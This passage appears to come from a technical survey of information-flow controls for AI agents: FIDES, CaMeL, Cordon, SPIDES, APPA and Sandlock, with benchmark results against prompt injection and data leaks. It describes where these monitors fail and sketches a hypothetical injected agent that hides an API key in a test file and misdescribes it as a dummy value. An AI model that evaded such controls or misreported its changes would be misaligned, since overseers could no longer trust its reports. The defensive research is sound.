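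In the payment-test run, removing the customer's name from the query should come before any of these measures. A cap on requests also adds little enough overhead for everyday use. Batching and padding justify their overhead mainly when a run has to hold a valuable secret, strict checks already cover the content of its requests, and the agent reads material where an attacker could have planted instructions.

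## Letting a run read secrets while tracking where they go

A credential proxy can keep the API key out of the payment-test run, but the agent has to read the error message containing the customer's name to repair the test. In some projects the agent also has to handle the key, for instance when old software reads it directly from the settings file. Controls on data the agent must read have to act after the read. The usual method is to label the data, copy the label onto everything the agent derives from it, and check for the label before anything leaves the run.

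### How one read marks everything after it

A label usually has two parts. Confidentiality records who may see the data, and integrity records whether an outsider could have written or altered it. Costa and colleagues describe a confidentiality scale with two levels, public and secret, and a finer one in which each label lists the permitted readers. When an agent combines data that readers *A* may see with data that readers *B* may see, only the readers on both lists, *A* ∩ *B*, may see the result.

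Suppose the developer lets only herself and the payment provider read the settings file, and only herself and the shop's support staff read the test output. The label on the agent's context then changes as follows:

| Step | Permitted readers of the context | Outside parties the agent may contact |
|---|---|---|
| The run starts | Everyone | All |
| The agent opens the settings file | The developer and the payment provider | The payment provider |
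| The agent reads the error message | The developer | None |

After the second read, the agent can't even call the payment provider that issued the key, because the call might contain the customer's name. It also can't run searches or downloads.

A compiler can follow each variable through an ordinary program. Tracking is coarser for a language model because the model draws on its whole context for every word it writes, so it is hard to establish which parts influenced a given sentence. The cautious solution is to give all the model's output the combined label of everything it has read.

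Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, studied this spread, known as label creep, by simulating teams of agents on thousands of random tasks, without a language model. They measured the share of tool calls that ended up with a sensitive label. With five agents and four sensitive calls out of 20, the share was about 5 percentage points higher when the team routed everything through a coordinator than when agents could pass results directly to each other. Giving the sensitive tools to only a few agents reduced the spread. Using more agents also reduced it, although the number of connections to monitor could then grow with the square of the team's size. None of these arrangements could reliably prevent label creep, and Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems also need ways to remove labels deliberately.

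Labels also have to cover choices that depend on labeled data, such as the agent's decision to search for help with declined cards because it found a live key. *SPA* (2026) describes a system that checks an agent's plan before running it. The system gives every step inside a conditional branch the label of the data that decided the branch, so the search for help would carry the key's label.

*GIF* (2026) tries to make labels less coarse. It estimates how strongly each earlier piece of text influenced the words of a proposed action, and a separate component then decides whether to allow the action. In the payment-test run, that component could allow a package download unrelated to the key, but a low estimate might also lead it to allow a request that did depend on the key.

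### FIDES, CaMeL and values the model cannot see

A value can't mark the model's context without entering it. In 2023, the software developer Simon Willison proposed dividing the work between two models. One plans and calls tools but never sees untrusted content. The other, called the quarantined model, reads that content but has no tools. Two designs from 2025, FIDES and CaMeL, combine this division with labels.

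CaMeL, by Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, keeps the steps an agent takes separate from the data those steps process. According to the survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), it restricts how outside data can influence the agent's behaviour.

FIDES is the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft. It hides data selectively:

1. A tool returns a result with a label.
2. If showing the result to the planning model would tighten the context's label, FIDES stores it in a variable and gives the model only the variable's name.
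3. The model can use that name in a later tool call. FIDES checks the labels against its policy and, if they pass, inserts the value.
4. If the model needs to know something about the value, it can ask the quarantined model, whose answer has to fit a fixed format.

This design suits the API key well. The planning model writes a request to the payment provider with the variable's name in place of the key, and FIDES fills in the key. The context's label doesn't change, so the agent can still search the web afterwards.

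The error message is harder to handle than the key. Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if the same sequence of tool calls solves it whatever the data contains. Passing a key to the provider is data-independent, but repairing a test is not, because the repair depends on what went wrong. The agent could ask the quarantined model which of five common faults the message describes. If the fault is not one of the five, the agent has to read the message directly, and the agent's context takes on the message's label.

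On the AgentDojo benchmark, FIDES stopped all the prompt injections when it had suitable policies. With those policies in force, it completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent using GPT-4o and 16% more using o1, an early reasoning model. With the policy checks off, the extra machinery reduced task completion by 6.3%. Hiding values therefore lowers task completion on its own, but raises it when a strict policy would otherwise block the agent. These figures come from older models, and newer ones may handle variables better.

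### Cordon's record of what came from what

Cordon, the staging runtime with the outbox, lets the agent read the settings file and records what the agent derives from it. Chen and colleagues call this record a lineage graph. It has a node for each tool result, pending file change and outgoing action, and an arrow from each node to every node it influenced.

In their example, an agent investigates a fault and reads a log that contains an API key. It summarises the log and uses the summary in a message to colleagues on Slack, a workplace chat service. The path in the graph is:

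log → summary → Slack message

Cordon forbids any path from secret data, or from anything derived from it, to an external destination not authorized to receive it. The rule applies even if the summary doesn't contain the text of the key. Cordon adds the arrows during the run and checks the graph before commit, so it doesn't have to rely on the model's account of where a message came from.

If the payment agent read the key and drafted a message to a contractor from what it had found, Cordon would therefore stop the message in the outbox. However, a live package download or search sends its request before Cordon checks the graph, so the lineage can only help to explain a leak afterwards. The rule, as Chen and colleagues word it, also covers only external destinations, so the agent could copy the key into a test file in the project without breaking it.

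Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 workflows, each of which led to a harmful effect:

| Arrangement | Stopped before commit | Noticed only after commit | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain execution | 0 | 0 | 45 |
| Adapters for existing defences | 14 | 5 | 26 |
| Cordon | 45 | 0 | 0 |

The suite pairs each of nine kinds of existing defence with each of five kinds of risk. The 14 is therefore a total across separate defences, and a combination of them might have stopped more. The researchers also wrote their own versions of these defences, as adapters, and designed the workflows around the kind of harm Cordon is meant to stop, which appears only when several steps combine. Two of the five risks, covering 18 workflows, involve secrets leaving the system. The other 27 workflows involve sensitive file changes and mass deletions.

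The result is good evidence that checking the whole run can reveal problems that checking single calls misses. It is weaker evidence of how often Cordon would stop a leak in ordinary use. Cordon's guarantees cover only operations that pass through the runtime and whose effects it can observe, and Chen and colleagues do not claim noninterference. On samples of two standard benchmarks with harmless tasks, Cordon completed about as many tasks as a plain agent, so the checks don't seem to hinder routine work.

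### The two policies of SPIDES

*SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) adapts the FIDES approach to agents that operate a web browser. One page can hold text from the shop that runs it, reviews by strangers and the user's saved card number, so a single label for the whole page would be useless. SPIDES relies on the operators of sites the user trusts to label the parts of their pages. It treats everything on other sites as public and untrusted.

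As in FIDES, the context has a label that can only become stricter, and SPIDES hides any text that would tighten it. The agent can ask to see a hidden value, but the context then takes on that value's label. Two policies decide what the agent may do next:

- **Trusted Action** requires that neither the context nor the action's input contains untrusted information. It prevents a planted instruction from placing an order or changing an account.
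- **Permitted Flow** requires that the receiving site is on the reader list of the context and of every hidden value in the action's input.

On a trusted site, where the user may have an account, clicks and form submissions must satisfy Trusted Action. Actions that only send data, such as filling in a form without submitting it, must satisfy at least one of the two policies, as must every action on an untrusted site. If an action fails the required check, SPIDES asks the user.

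Because either condition is enough, SPIDES can allow accidental leaks. Suppose a browser agent reads the API key on the payment provider's website, which is trusted, and has seen nothing untrusted. If it then types the key into a search box by mistake, Trusted Action holds and SPIDES allows it, even though the search company isn't allowed to read the key. The rule assumes that if no attacker influenced the decision, the release presumably serves the user's purpose. This is sensible against prompt injection, but it doesn't cover mistakes like the one in the payment-test run, where the agent put a customer's name into a search with no attacker involved.

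Whether SPIDES would stop that search depends on the integrity label. If the site marks the name as untrusted because a customer typed it into an order form, Trusted Action fails once the agent uses the name. SPIDES then checks the reader list, finds that the search company isn't on it, and asks the user. If the site marks the error message as its own trusted text, SPIDES lets the name go to the search company without asking the user.

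Zverev and colleagues tested SPIDES on MicroNet, a closed set of 28 websites with 56 harmless tasks and 56 attacks. They assumed the worst case, in which an attacker controls the model's output once the model has seen untrusted text. SPIDES blocked every attack with all five models. SOPGuard, a defence that asks the user only when data moves from one site to another, let 53% to 73% succeed. SPIDES completed 67% to 86% of the harmless tasks, depending on the model, and asked for an average of 1.84 approvals per completed task, compared with SOPGuard's 0.22.

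Every element in the test had a correct label, and the simulated user always recognised an unsafe request. The design rules out the attacks under those conditions, so the zero result mainly confirms that the software follows the design. On the real web, site operators would need to write the labels and keep them up to date. Reader lists that name whole sites are also too coarse to prevent some leaks. A list that allows an address to be saved in a site's account settings also allows it to be posted in a public comment on that site.

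### What an agent can do after a refusal

In all these systems, a run can reach a point where every useful request breaks a rule. *APPA* includes a short proof that further reading cannot help, because each read can only shorten the list of permitted readers. Its system looks for authorised ways to proceed and reports any it finds to the agent along with the refusal.

APPA checks a call before it runs, using the label that the context would have afterwards. This matters for tools that read and send in one step. In one test scenario, a tool reads a confidential ledger and emails it to an outside party. A monitor that checked only the current label would approve the call, since the agent has read nothing secret yet, and would detect the leak only after the email was sent. APPA adds the ledger's label first and blocks the call before the read. When a permitted call returns, APPA checks the result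 before it reaches the model, in case it is more sensitive than the tool's description indicated.

The routes solve different problems:

| Route | What it resolves | Possible use in the payment-test run |
|---|---|---|
| Completing a required step | The policy demands an earlier action | The agent runs a required secret scan before an upload |
| Approval of one exact call | The destination may not receive the data | The developer approves a particular search query |
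| A trusted cleaning program | The data contains something the destination may not see | The program removes the customer's name from the error message |
| A trusted labelling program | The data has no label | The program labels the output of a new test tool |
| A child branch | A read would tighten the context's label | A temporary copy of the agent opens the settings file |

The child branch is the most useful route for the API key, but the agent has to choose it before reading the settings file. The child is a temporary copy that starts with the parent's context and label, opens the file and returns an answer, such as "live" or "test", in a format the parent fixed in advance. The format can include numbers within a range and choices from a closed list, but no free text. The rest of the child's context then disappears, and the parent can continue to search if the policy allows the answer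 to be public. Even a yes or no reveals something, and *APPA* lets whoever writes the policy decide whether to release it.

As with a discarded staged run, APPA can delete the child's context but can't recall a query the child has sent. The child's requests therefore need the same checks as the parent's.

On Bench-Corp, a set of 20 simulated office scenarios, the agent completed 88% to 90% of its runs with three models, and no attack succeeded in any of the 600 runs. With one model, completion fell from 88% to 35% when the researchers removed the suggested routes, and to 56.5% when they removed child branches instead. Still no attack succeeded, so the recovery routes account for much of the completion rate, and the blocking rules account for the lack of successful attacks.

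Two FIDES configurations let 26% to 35% of attacks through on the same scenarios. This is weak evidence against FIDES itself, because the policies the researchers wrote for it left out some rules the scenarios test, such as exact recipients and the order of steps. On another benchmark, one FIDES configuration completed more tasks than APPA with one of the models.

### When the permitted destination is the observer

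Mohammadi and colleagues found a case where label tracking did not help. They built a policy modelled on FIDES and ran it on the 150 hidden-topic tasks from their tests of early lookups.

| Policy | Topics identified | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| FIDES-style labels | 0.131 | 0.100 to 0.162 |
| No control | 0.104 | 0.076 to 0.133 |
| Rewriting sensitive arguments | 0.029 | 0.016 to 0.044 |

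The first two intervals overlap, so the labels may not have made matters worse, but they brought no measurable improvement.

The rules for destinations explain this result. The policy labelled data by subject, such as medical, legal or financial, and listed the subjects each destination could receive, so a legal question could go to a legal research service. That is a reasonable way to keep data from the wrong recipient, but in this test the permitted recipient is also the one trying to learn the topic. Simpler policies that blocked any call containing text from sensitive sources leaked less, because they also refused many calls to suitable destinations.

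The result doesn't contradict the tests on AgentDojo. Costa and colleagues designed FIDES to prevent attackers from misdirecting an agent, and their threat model treats the user's own messages as public. Mohammadi and colleagues wanted to hide what those messages imply. They also implemented the baseline themselves, so the figure applies to this kind of policy and not necessarily to every configuration of FIDES.

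In the payment-test run, labels could stop the API key from reaching the search company, which doesn't need it. But if the developer permits the search company to receive error messages, it also receives the customer's name in them. A label policy determines who may receive a piece of data, but a second control, such as rewriting, is needed to remove the parts a permitted recipient has no use for.

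### Separate stages for secrets and for the network

A different design gives secrets and network access to different processes. Wang and Zheng's Sandlock supports this with pipelines. Each stage runs in its own sandbox and passes its output to the next through a pipe, a one-way channel between programs. The stage that reads private data has no network access, while the stage that connects to the network can't open the private files and receives only the first stage's output.

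In the small code example, one stage reads a private data file and the next converts the text to capital letters. Only the first stage may open the folder that holds the file, so an attacker who took over the second would get whatever came through the pipe but nothing else from that folder. A test confirmed that a stage without permission could not read a private folder that its neighbour could. The operating system enforces this separation, so it does not depend on tracing influence through a language model.

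Wang and Zheng point out that Sandlock doesn't check what goes through the pipe. The person who designs the stages also has to divide the task sensibly, since Sandlock can't determine whether the stage with network access will need private data.

For the payment-test run, the first stage would hold the settings file and the order data and run the test. If the test has to contact the payment provider, the developer would need to make an exception for that one host. The second stage would search the web and download packages, and it would never receive the API key, whatever its agent tried. But if the first stage passed on the full error message, the customer's name in it would reach the second stage and could leak from there. The first stage should instead pass on only an error code from the provider's published list, much as an APPA child returns an answer in a fixed format.

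The stages also need separate model contexts. If one agent reads the output of the first stage and then writes the search queries for the second, it can put the name in a query without using the pipe. The developer could run a model on her own machine for the first stage and let another agent do the searching. The second agent would know little about the fault, so its search results would be less useful, but the developer would have only one short message to check instead of every request.

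### Reviewing reads at commit

Commit is also a point where data can leave, because everyone with access to the project can then read the diff. If the diff contains data that some of those people may not see, approving it is a declassification. With reader lists, the condition for committing without such a decision is simple:

readers of the project ⊆ permitted readers of the diff

If the payment agent has copied the API key into a test file and the project is public, the condition fails. Someone then has to decide whether the key may be released, most obviously the developer who reviews the diff.

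She can't decide that from the diff alone. A string of 32 random characters in a test may be an invented value or the live key, and a customer in the test data may be fictional or real. To tell the difference, she needs to know that the agent opened the settings file and read an error message from a real order. Of AgentFS, YoloFS and Cordon, only Cordon records this, and its review screen would have to show the lineage next to the changed lines.

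A list of reads also helps software check the diff. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) describes a checker that receives each of an agent's outgoing messages and every record that may have influenced it. The checker can therefore detect paraphrases, selective deletions and coded references, which a filter given only the message would probably miss. A staging system could apply the same method to a diff. For the API key, searching the diff for an exact copy would be enough to catch the most likely mistake, and a trusted program could do this without showing the key to the reviewer.

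Cautious labelling makes such a review less informative. If the agent opened the settings file before it made any edits, all three changed files carry the key's label, and the developer sees the same warning three times. She will soon learn to ignore it. Under FIDES, the key stays in a variable unless the agent asks to see it, so a warning would appear only where the agent had used the value, and the review would be short enough for her to take seriously.

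She should also rely on the recorded reads more than on the agent's description of its changes. A prompt injection that got the agent to hide a key in a test file could also get it to call the line a dummy value. Chen and colleagues' rules require each approval to apply to one object, one action, one destination and a limited time. If she approves the diff for the shop's private repository, that approval shouldn't permit the agent to publish the code a month later.
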